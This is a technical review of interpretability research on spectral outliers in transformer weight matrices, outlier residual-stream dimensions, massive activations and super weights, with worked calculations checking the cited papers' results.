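In the 4,096 × 4,096 example, the edge in these units is 4. The single weight of 100 gives a trap at 4.85, and the offset gives one at 12.3. Chance variation is too small to explain either trap, because the top singular value of a noise matrix this large varies by only about 0.2 out of 128 from draw to draw. The wide column and the diffuse piece give no traps.

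The shuffle keeps the value of every weight and destroys only the arrangement, so the test depends only on the histogram of the weights. A trap means that the histogram contains a few extreme values or has a nonzero mean. The name is misleading, because the shuffle erases any correlation between rows and columns. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, describe traps as anomalous perturbations of rank one or more in the weight matrix. The diffuse piece of strength 200 is such a perturbation but leaves no trap.

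Heavy-tailed weights can also produce traps without any single anomalous cause. Suppose the chance that a weight exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-k}$. The largest of $n^2$ weights is then about $n^{2/k}$, and it produces a trap if it exceeds about $\sqrt n$. In wide matrices, this happens whenever $k$ is below 4. Conjecture saw very heavy tails in Pythia models early in training, long before anyone would expect overfitting. Prakash and Martin say their theory does not depend on a particular tail. In their networks, they found that traps came more often from several moderately large weights than from a single very large one.

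The test can count an offset as a trap only if the tool does not subtract the mean of the weights first. None of the five steps subtracts it, and the 2025 paper by Prakash and Martin calls the matrix $\frac1N W^\top W$ "un-centred". Martin and Hinrichs attribute traps to a few very large entries or to rank-one perturbations, and they allow that a trap may be a harmless shift in the mean, because training does not control the mean. If the software follows the published steps, an offset of 0.05 standard deviations counts as a trap in a matrix 4,096 wide. Subtracting the mean before the shuffle would remove the offset without making large weights harder to detect.

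### Traps late in training

The case for traps as a sign of overfitting comes from small networks trained for an extremely long time. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then much later begins to succeed on those too. Prakash and Martin kept training past this point and found that performance on new examples declined again while training accuracy stayed near perfect, which they call anti-grokking.

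Their first network has three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images. It performed best after about a million updates, but training continued to ten million. The second is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number. The third is an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learned invented facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of these facts to answer questions it had not seen.

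| Network | Traps before success on new examples | Traps during success | Traps during the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, average of 8 matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The paper plots counts by layer for the GPT-2-style model, and they show the same pattern. On new examples, the modular-addition network scored 0.40 before it generalised, 0.97 at its best and 0.68 on average during the decline. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a predecessor of the paper, reports a fall to chance on both MNIST and modular addition.

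The strongest part of this evidence is that a network has no traps before it generalises. It has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy at that stage too, so traps are not simply a sign of memorisation. The pattern in the counts is qualitatively the same across random seeds and repeated shuffles. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, the MNIST network had fewer traps in its first layer and a much smaller decline.

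It is less clear that the number of traps measures how bad the overfitting is. The second MNIST layer had one trap with or without weight decay, so the evidence comes from the first layer, where the spread is nearly as large as the mean. Another experiment tested whether traps just reflect the overall size of the weights. All three layers had traps during the decline, with an average of 5.5 in the last layer. That layer connects 200 units to 10 outputs, so it has only ten singular values, and counting more than half of them as outliers leaves hardly any bulk to fit. The norm of the weights also rose from about 17 to 28 during the decline, so the traps and the growth in the weights occurred together.

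An offset can produce at most one trap per matrix, because a constant matrix has rank one. The modular-addition network had between three and seven traps in every matrix, so large single weights must have produced most of them, unless the fit is poor for matrices this small. At a width of 128, a weight of only about 11 standard deviations is enough to produce a trap. Prakash and Martin's histograms show extreme weights in all three layers of the MNIST network during the decline, which fits this explanation.

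For the GPT-2-style model, the paper leaves out the matrix of position embeddings, which holds one learned vector for each position in the text, on the grounds that it is a lookup table and not a standard linear map. This is reasonable, since the random baseline was meant for matrices that transform inputs. Sequences in this task are also at most ten tokens long, so training can shape at most ten rows of the table. But the modular-addition counts include the token embedding, which is also a lookup table and has seven traps, tied for the highest count. The paper does not explain the difference.

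The results for the GPT-2-style model are also the hardest to assess. The paper gives 1.5 million updates as both the length of the run and the time of the first checkpoint from the declining phase, so it is unclear how much of the decline the run covers.

### Replacing a trap with noise

Prakash and Martin accept that some traps are harmless, and they propose a way to find out which ones matter without any test data. The trap belongs to the shuffled matrix, which the model never uses, so they first map it back to the original positions of the weights. They then replace that part of the layer with a random vector and run the original and altered models on random inputs. For the two transformers these are random tokens, and for the MNIST network they are Gaussian noise with a preset mean and standard deviation. The score for trap $k$ is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two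 output distributions,

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{altered}}(x)\big)\big]$$

which is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they differ. In all three networks, traps with a higher score changed the test error more when removed. The scale depends on the model, so scores from different models are not comparable.

The score measures how much the model relies on a trap, not how much harm the trap does. Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so a component the model needs to answer correctly counts as harmful. They report that replacing most traps either lowered test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, or had a very small effect. This would be expected if the network had come to use the extreme weights to compute its answers, whether or not those weights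 caused the decline. They also found that concentration on a few coordinates predicts harm only weakly and inconsistently.

The harm is clearer in one case, where the MNIST network tended to classify images as a 5 late in training and replacing a trap in its first layer greatly reduced this bias. The leading singular vector of that layer, drawn as an image, had changed from noise to a smooth template and then to something like a digit. But when Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of each image, the network still put most of them into a few classes, especially 5, and it did the same with Gaussian noise of matching brightness. They conclude that the network had come to rely more on the overall magnitude of the input than on the shape of the digit. The leading singular vector therefore resembled a digit but behaved like a measure of scale. A spike in a language model could be misread in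 the same way if someone interprets it from the tokens its direction resembles without checking what it responds to.

If one removes such a trap and continues training, it typically comes back, which suggests that the same data and optimiser keep producing it.

### Traps in gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin also ran the shuffling test on OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They plot the number of traps in each layer and describe the totals as large. They suggest that large language models may be overfitting in potentially harmful ways, but say the result is only a screening and does not establish harm. They also warn against using trap counts as general scores of quality or safety.

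That caution is justified, because overfitting is only one of several explanations for a trap. The matrices of a large model are wide, so a mean of one or two hundredths of a standard deviation is enough to produce a trap if the tool does not centre the weights. Heavy-tailed weights also produce traps, and super weights (single weights whose removal badly damages a model) might too. The evidence from the small networks doesn't settle which explanation applies to gpt-oss. Their training histories were known, and their matrices had no traps while the networks did well, but gpt-oss has no earlier, trap-free copy to compare with.

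Subtracting each matrix's mean before shuffling would take little compute and would show how many of the traps are offsets. The output-divergence test also takes little compute and needs only random tokens, so it could run on gpt-oss too, but the paper reports it only for the three small networks.

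## Outlier dimensions of the residual stream

Outlier dimensions have extreme values on most tokens, while massive activations occur on only a few. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that massive activations in Llama 2 7B occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and on two types of token, the starting token and the first full stop or newline. In BERT, up to 95% of tokens have abnormally large values in the outlier coordinates.

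Averaging over tokens hides this difference. A coordinate that is 1,000 on one token in 512 and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of about 44, the same as a coordinate that is 44 on every token. The causes may differ too. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block, whereas BERT's outlier dimensions stand out in the parameters of its normalisation layers.

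### Removing two coordinates from BERT

By 2021, several studies had found that BERT still works after many of its weights are removed. However, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that removing 48 particular parameters, out of about 110 million, seriously damages the model.

BERT adds each block's output to the residual stream and then applies LayerNorm to the sum, so the learned gains and biases act on the stream itself. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. They set the gain and bias of both to zero in the final LayerNorm of each of the 12 layers (48 parameters in total), which makes both coordinates zero at the output of every layer. They then measured the model's loss at guessing hidden words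 in Wikipedia text, which is 2.30 for the intact model.

| Gains and biases set to zero | Loss, 24 parameters | Loss, 48 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest gains, with their biases | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases, with their gains | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Coordinate 381 | 2.44 | |
| Coordinate 308 | 3.32 | |
| Coordinates 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

Removing both coordinates raises the loss by 2.23, almost twice the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model typically gives the correct word falls by a factor of about nine. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, removing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In GPT-2 large, removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six increased the perplexity more than 300-fold.

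Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from both the size of the parameters and their repeated position across layers. The comparison with the largest biases is imperfect because in eight of the 12 layers the largest bias belongs to dimension 308 or 381, so that test removed some of the same parameters.

The parameters also suggest that coordinate 381 acts as a nearly constant offset, which counts as mechanical structure. In layer 11 its gain is 0.185, against an average of 0.817, and its bias is 1.234, by far the largest in the layer. Its output there is 0.185 times the normalised value plus 1.234, which is nearly the same on every token unless the normalised value is very large. Coordinate 308 has a gain of 1.671 in the same layer, which amplifies any variation along it.

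Kovaleva and colleagues then tested BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. When they removed both coordinates after training the model on each task, its score for judging sentence similarity fell by 44 points and its score for judging grammaticality by 32. When they removed the coordinates before training, the scores fell by only 1.6 and 2.9. BERT can evidently learn these tasks without the two coordinates, but it does much worse if they are removed after it has learned to use them. The small drops are weaker evidence than they seem that the coordinates hold no content, since even a randomly initialised BERT can learn these tasks fairly well.

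Which coordinates become outliers appears to be an accident of training. Copies of BERT-base from two public repositories have outliers at different coordinates and with different signs. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT from scratch, the gain and bias of coordinate 417 began to drift away from those of the other coordinates after about 50,000 updates, roughly when the loss began to fall.

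### Rogue dimensions and word similarity

In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to these coordinates through a different problem. Researchers often compare the vectors of two words by cosine similarity, which divides their dot product by their lengths. In models such as GPT-2, this measure made almost any two words look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel split the similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ into one contribution per coordinate,

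$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. All four models they studied have 768 coordinates and 12 layers. The table shows the share of the average similarity that came from the largest contributor, which they called a rogue dimension. It also shows how much of the variance in the original similarities remained predictable after they deleted the top one or three coordinates.

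| Model and layer | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without the top one | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 97% | 3% | 2% |

In two older models that give each word a fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

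In XLNet's last layer, for example, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460, and the square of 180 is 32,400. If coordinate 667 were exactly 180 on every token, two unrelated words would have a cosine similarity of about 32,400/32,860, or 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, presumably because the coordinate varies between tokens.

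Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

This seems to contradict the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues found, but they removed a coordinate in every layer, and they too found little harm when they removed it only in the last one. The outliers therefore seem to matter mainly to the layers in between. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed the coordinate through its gain and bias, after LayerNorm had divided by a standard deviation that includes it. Their test shows whether the model reads the coordinate, but not whether it depends on the coordinate's effect on the scale of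 the others. Both groups replaced the coordinate with zero. Replacing it with its average would keep any constant offset and remove only the variation, which would help show whether the model needs the offset or the variation.

The rogue dimensions often had distinctive values at the first position and on full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two tokens at the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Some rogue dimensions may therefore be partly massive activations. Token frequency is another proposed cause. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one, the similarities agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer, so the original vectors already contained this information about word meaning, mostly in other coordinates.

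### Why the extremes fall on single coordinates

Since rotating the residual stream and its matrices together barely changes a transformer's output, one would expect large values to spread over many coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues measured the departure from this expectation with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations of a vector's coordinates from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If such a vector has 4,096 coordinates with standard deviation 1, setting one of them to 20 raises the kurtosis to about 35. In their 200-million-parameter model, the residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell almost exactly to 3 when they randomly rotated the same values.

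Models can develop outlier dimensions without LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains, though the gains may still amplify them. The gains are a plausible cause because they scale each coordinate separately and BERT's outliers show up in them. But when Elhage and colleagues replaced them with a single gain shared by all coordinates, the extreme values remained and were, if anything, more extreme. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the learned gains altogether, and the resulting model had the highest kurtosis of those they compared.

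The rotation experiment that removed the extreme coordinates from the stream had two versions. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the extreme coordinates reappeared in the blocks' rotated inputs. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight extremes remained in those inputs. So the blocks seem to build outlier dimensions together, in the coordinates that their weight matrices share.

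That points towards the training algorithm. Adam keeps running averages $m$ of each weight's gradient and $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On the first update, this is nearly a step of fixed size for every weight, against the sign of its gradient. Leaving the minus sign aside, for two weights with gradient (1, 0.01), plain gradient descent moves along (1, 0.01), while Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, let Adam take its step and rotate back, the same gradient moves the weights along (1, 0). Gradient descent gives the same step in both cases.

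Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, although the gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many updates to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment in a model of that size, but Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question. One possibility is that a weak but steady push could keep increasing a constant offset in one coordinate, because Adam moves a weight whose gradient is tiny but always has the same sign about as fast as one with a large gradient.

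He and colleagues found that the architecture matters as well. They computed kurtosis differently, from each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, so that 1 means no outliers and the maximum equals the width of the model. Switching a 125-million-parameter model from Adam to SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam in a learned, rotated set of coordinates, reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved text prediction. Removing the standard normalisation layers while keeping Adam also reduced kurtosis, from 25.6 to 3.6 under the default settings. They suggest that the extreme outliers of large models come from Adam and normalisation together.

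He and colleagues explain the role of normalisation by arguing that outliers accompany a state in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly parallel. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, also had an average correlation between tokens above 0.8. But one outlier dimension can produce both numbers. If all tokens share a single large coordinate and are otherwise unrelated, an average similarity of $c$ in a model of width $d$ gives a kurtosis of about $c^2 d$, which is 1,311 for $c = 0.8$ and $d = 2{,}048$. The correlation may therefore result from the outlier rather than cause it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous.

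Other work also suggests that Adam's behaviour depends on the basis. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, report that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues saw no such effect, but they rotated only the stream, which leaves much of the weights' own structure in place. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a matrix written as a product $UV^\top$, whose inner coordinates can be rotated without changing the product. These rotations don't affect training with gradient descent, Shampoo or Muon, but they do affect training with Adam. In this setting, gradient descent from small starting values favours low-rank solutions and Adam doesn't, so the choice of optimiser may affect spikes as well as outlier dimensions. Comparing the singular values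 of Caples and Neuhaus's two models would show whether spikes remain when the outlier coordinates disappear.

### Bands in the attention matrices

Outlier dimensions may be detectable in the weights. Dewage and colleagues looked for band outliers in the attention matrices. For each matrix, they computed the length of every residual-stream coordinate's column (or row, in the output matrix) and flagged coordinates whose length was more than four standard deviations above the average. They called a coordinate persistent if they flagged it in at least three layers for the same type of matrix.

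In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise with standard deviation 1, column lengths average 64 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The rule would flag a column longer than about 66.8, which is 4% above average. About one noise matrix in eight would have such a column, but the chance that any coordinate would be flagged in at least three of 32 layers is below one in a million. Persistence across layers is therefore good evidence of learned structure, even if the bands are not large.

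Dewage and colleagues found 11 persistent coordinates in BERT, 54 in Llama 2 7B and 164 in Llama 3 8B. Several match coordinates that other researchers had already identified. The table shows the number of layers in which each coordinate has a band.

| Model (layers) | Coordinate | Query | Key | Value | Output | Named elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (12) | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Yes, as an outlier dimension |
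| BERT-base (12) | 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | Yes, as an outlier dimension |
| RoBERTa-base (12) | 588 | not given | not given | not given | 12 | Yes, as an outlier dimension |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 | Yes, for massive activations |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 | Not for massive activations |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 | Not for massive activations |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Unknown |

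The matches in BERT and RoBERTa are very unlikely to be luck. If 11 persistent coordinates were drawn at random from 768, they would include both 308 and 381 about once in 5,000 draws. In RoBERTa, 588 is the only persistent coordinate in the output matrices and the only one Kovaleva and colleagues found by looking for long rows in the weights that write the feed-forward output. So two different parts of the model write to the same coordinate with unusually large weights.

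For Llama 2 the match is partial. Coordinate 2533 has a band in the query matrix of every layer. Coordinate 1415, the other one with massive activations, is not among the three that Dewage and colleagues list for this model, though it could be among the 54. Coordinate 1512 has a band in every output matrix but no massive activations. It could still be an outlier dimension in the BERT sense, moderately large on most tokens, because Sun, Chen and colleagues were looking for rarer and more extreme activations. Their paper predates Llama 3, so it doesn't cover coordinate 4055. Running both models on ordinary text and recording each coordinate's typical size would show whether 1512 and 4055 are outlier dimensions in this sense.

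Bands also do not show which coordinates matter most. Removing coordinate 308 from BERT does far more damage than removing 381, yet no query or key matrix has an unusually long column for 308. The lengths also come from the raw weights, without the gains that multiply the inputs. A column three times the usual length has no unusual effect if its gain is a third of the usual size, so a band in a reading matrix may only compensate for a small gain.

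### When a band produces a spike

Because the largest singular value is at least the length of the longest column or row, a band outlier forces a spike if it is longer than the random edge. Suppose a query, key or value matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and is noise except for one column, $r$ times as long as the others. Ordinary columns have length $\sigma\sqrt m$, so the column alone passes the edge of $\sigma(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$ when

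$$r > 1+\sqrt{n/m}$$

The noise in the other columns adds to the column's effect, so a spike appears at a smaller $r$, when $r^2 > 1+\sqrt{n/m}$. The table compares these lengths with the length at which Dewage and colleagues' rule would flag the column in an otherwise random matrix.

| Shape of matrix | Rule flags the column at | A spike appears at | Column alone exceeds the edge at |
|---|---|---|---|
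| 4,096 × 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 1.04 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 (Llama 3 8B keys and values) | 1.09 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 128 × 896 (Qwen2.5-0.5B keys and values) | 1.25 | 1.91 | 3.65 |

Column lengths vary more in trained matrices than in noise, which raises the threshold at which the rule flags a column. There is still a wide range in which a band is real and persistent but produces no spike. This range is wider in models with shared key and value heads, because their key and value matrices have shorter columns.

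Several weak bands can together produce a spike. Llama 2 7B has 33 persistent coordinates in its query matrices. Suppose that the columns at these coordinates were 1.3 times the usual length in a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix with standard deviation 1. The matrix would have no spike if the extra parts of these columns were unrelated to each other. If they all pointed in the same direction, they would form a rank-one piece of strength 305 and produce a spike at 319, far above the edge of 128. The spike's reading direction would have an entry of about 0.17 at each of the 33 coordinates, so someone looking for a single dominant entry would miss its connection to the bands.

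Dewage and colleagues report how many layers have each band, but not the bands' lengths or the singular vectors, so their results don't show which bands are long enough to produce a spike. For Llama 2, one could check entry 2533 in the leading reading directions of each query matrix. If a spike and the band were the same structure, that entry would be near 1 in the spike's reading direction.

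## Massive activations and the weights that create them

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if it is above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the second of 32 layers. Its massive channels, coordinates 1415 and 2533, reach values in the hundreds or thousands, while the median is about 0.2. The researchers also searched Llama 2 for outlier dimensions, using a separate rule that requires large values on many tokens and layers in over 90% of texts. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which is a massive channel.

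### Step-up and step-down blocks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest values through several models and measured what each block adds to the residual stream. They call a block that writes massive activations a step-up block and one that cancels them a step-down block. They number the blocks in one sequence, with odd numbers for attention blocks and even numbers for feed-forward blocks.

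| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block here is a feed-forward block in the first fifth of the network. The step-down blocks are all in the last tenth, and some are attention blocks. The blocks in between add 100 to 1,000 times less to the massive channels, so the values stay nearly constant until a step-down block adds their negative.

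### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of the gate and up matrices that belong to hidden unit $i$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the entry of the down matrix through which that unit writes to coordinate $k$. With the learned gains folded into $g_i$ and $u_i$, the block's output at coordinate $k$ is

$$F(x)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked 1,024 sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that on tokens with massive activations, SiLU changes neither the direction nor the length of the gate vector much. Dropping it gives

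$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Since $x^\top U_k x$ equals $x^\top U_k^\top x$, one can replace $U_k$ with its symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_j$ of length one, so

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2$$

For the massive channels of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Call it $\lambda$ and its eigenvector $s$. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so $s\cdot x = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, and

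$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The paper's last line has $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ instead, which omits the square.

The vector $s$ is the trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it is nearly the same for all the massive channels, and the weights suggest why. In the step-up blocks, the down matrix has abnormally large entries for certain hidden units, and the gate and up rows of those units are nearly parallel. For a single unit whose two rows have cosine $c$, the symmetric part of $g_iu_i^\top$ has only two nonzero eigenvalues,

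$$\tfrac12\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\,(c+1) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\,(c-1)$$

If the rows are unrelated, $c$ is near zero and the eigenvalues are nearly equal and opposite, so neither dominates. If $c$ is 0.95, one eigenvalue is 39 times as large as the other in magnitude. When one such unit writes to several coordinates, the matrices $S_k$ differ only by the factor $D_{ki}$, so they share a trigger direction and produce values in fixed ratios.

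The published magnitudes are consistent with fixed ratios between massive activations. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the four massive activations have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These probably form two pairs, one for each token, with ratios of 1.69 and 1.68.

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that first tokens have an average length of 3.49 just before the feed-forward block of layer 2, with a component of about 1.5 along the direction that triggers the block. If $\theta$ is the angle between the token and this direction, then $\cos\theta \approx 0.43$ and, with $d = 4096$, $d\cos^2\theta \approx 757$. After the block, the average length is 932. The smaller pair of massive values, 802 and 477, forms a vector of length 933, so it probably belongs to the first token. To produce these values, the two channels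 would need eigenvalues of about 1.06 and 0.63 in size. An ordinary token, with a cosine of about 1/64, would receive only about 1 in the larger channel, because the first token is about 27 times better aligned with the trigger direction and the output grows with the square of the cosine.

With the same eigenvalue, the formula as printed would give 29 instead of 802. The larger pair of values requires a cosine of 0.78, and perfect alignment would produce at most about 4,300. This calculation ignores the learned gains and assumes that the two papers' directions are the same.

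The quadratic form gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but the real block does not. If the input points opposite to the trigger direction, $g_i\cdot x$ is large and negative, and SiLU maps it almost to zero, so only one sign of the trigger direction produces a massive activation.

The learned gains multiply both the gate row and the up row, so doubling them along the trigger direction makes the output four times larger. This may be part of why *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes the emergence of massive activations jointly to the RMSNorm and feed-forward parameters of one layer.

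But massive activations do not require this kind of block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7B models from scratch and changed only the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard gated block and 3,369 with an older two-layer block without a gate. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with attention blocks only, and in both of these models it built up gradually over many layers. Turning off weight decay in the standard model raised the maximum to 12,275 without improving the model's predictions, so the size of the activations is a poor guide to their usefulness.

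### Why first tokens and delimiters set it off

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary in the first position and counted how many produced massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% did (31,887 of 32,000), and the lowest share among the seven models tested was 98.40%. The same tokens rarely produce massive activations in later positions, so whether a token produces them depends far more on its position than on its meaning.

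The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head. The attention block therefore multiplies the normalised first token by the same matrix in every text, the sum of $W_OW_V$ over all heads. In the early layers, this matrix turns the vector towards the trigger direction. A token in a later position also receives value vectors from earlier tokens, which usually turn it in other directions. In layer 2 of Llama 2, Wang and colleagues found that the same token has a much smaller component along the trigger direction when it comes second than when it comes first.

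Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings have barely changed from their initial values. But when Wang and colleagues put random vectors in the first position, these still ended up longer than the vectors of ordinary later tokens, though sometimes shorter than those of real first tokens. The fixed matrix therefore seems to cause much of the turning, whatever the token.

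Sun, Chen and colleagues list Mistral 7B among the models with massive activations on the starting token, but Wang and colleagues found none on its first tokens. The two groups may have counted different tokens as the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that causal attention, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, is one cause of massive activations. The disagreement weakens this suggestion because Mistral's different attention scheme is part of their evidence.

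Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose a similar explanation for full stops and newlines. These tokens' embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned RMSNorm gains, so they are unusually long after normalisation. Several heads then attend mostly to the token itself, as they do at the first position, and the same fixed matrices turn its vector towards the trigger.

Wang and colleagues conclude instead that attention plays almost no role for these tokens. They removed every attention block from Llama 2 7B and fed each vocabulary item through the model separately. Four of the five tokens with the longest vectors after layer 2 were the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the start-of-text marker, so the embeddings of these tokens alone can activate the block.

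But attention must still matter in ordinary text, because only the first full stop or newline has massive activations in Llama 2 7B. A second full stop has the same embedding, Llama does not add position vectors to its embeddings, and the feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so only attention could make the two different. Neither explanation shows how attention does this.

### Super weights

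In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for the weights that create massive activations by finding the layer where both the input and the output of the down matrix contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the hidden unit and the position of the extreme output gives the coordinate, which together identify one weight. They then removed this weight and repeated the search until the massive activations were much smaller. Most models had three or fewer of these super weights, and Phi-3 mini had the most, with six.

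The locations of the super weights fit the quadratic account well. The super weight is in layer 2 and writes to coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and it is in layer 4 and writes to coordinate 4743 in Llama 2 13B. Both layers are the step-up blocks of their models, and both coordinates are massive channels. In Phi-3 mini, two hidden units in different layers each have three super weights, which write to the same three coordinates. A single unit that writes to several coordinates would give them all the same trigger direction.

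Yu and colleagues tested the original Llama-7B on seven benchmarks and two collections of text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove one super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove it and restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance. The super weight has no obvious semantic content, but without it Llama-7B assigns too much probability to common words and punctuation, about twice as much as the intact model to "the" and ten times as much to the comma. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the altered model's top prediction is "the" with 9%.

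Restoring the massive activation after removing the super weight recovers about 43% of the lost accuracy but reverses only about 10% of the increase in loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Yu and colleagues infer that super weights work only partly through massive activations, since a super weight writes to its coordinate on every token. The recovery may also be incomplete because they restored only one value, while Llama-7B may, like Llama 2 7B, have massive activations on a second token. Removing the weight reduced the massive activation by only 75%, so other weights must contribute to it.

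*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tests whether super weights can be trained separately. One experiment trains only the largest 100 to 8,192 candidates and freezes everything else, a much broader set than the one to six weights that Yu and colleagues found in each model. Another experiment also trains each weight's neighbours in the matrix, but the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the neighbouring columns should have no special connection to that weight.

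A similar concentration occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which split the feed-forward block into many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the model's output depends heavily on a very small number of these networks. A natural next step is to check whether those few networks contain the step-up units.

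### Singular defects

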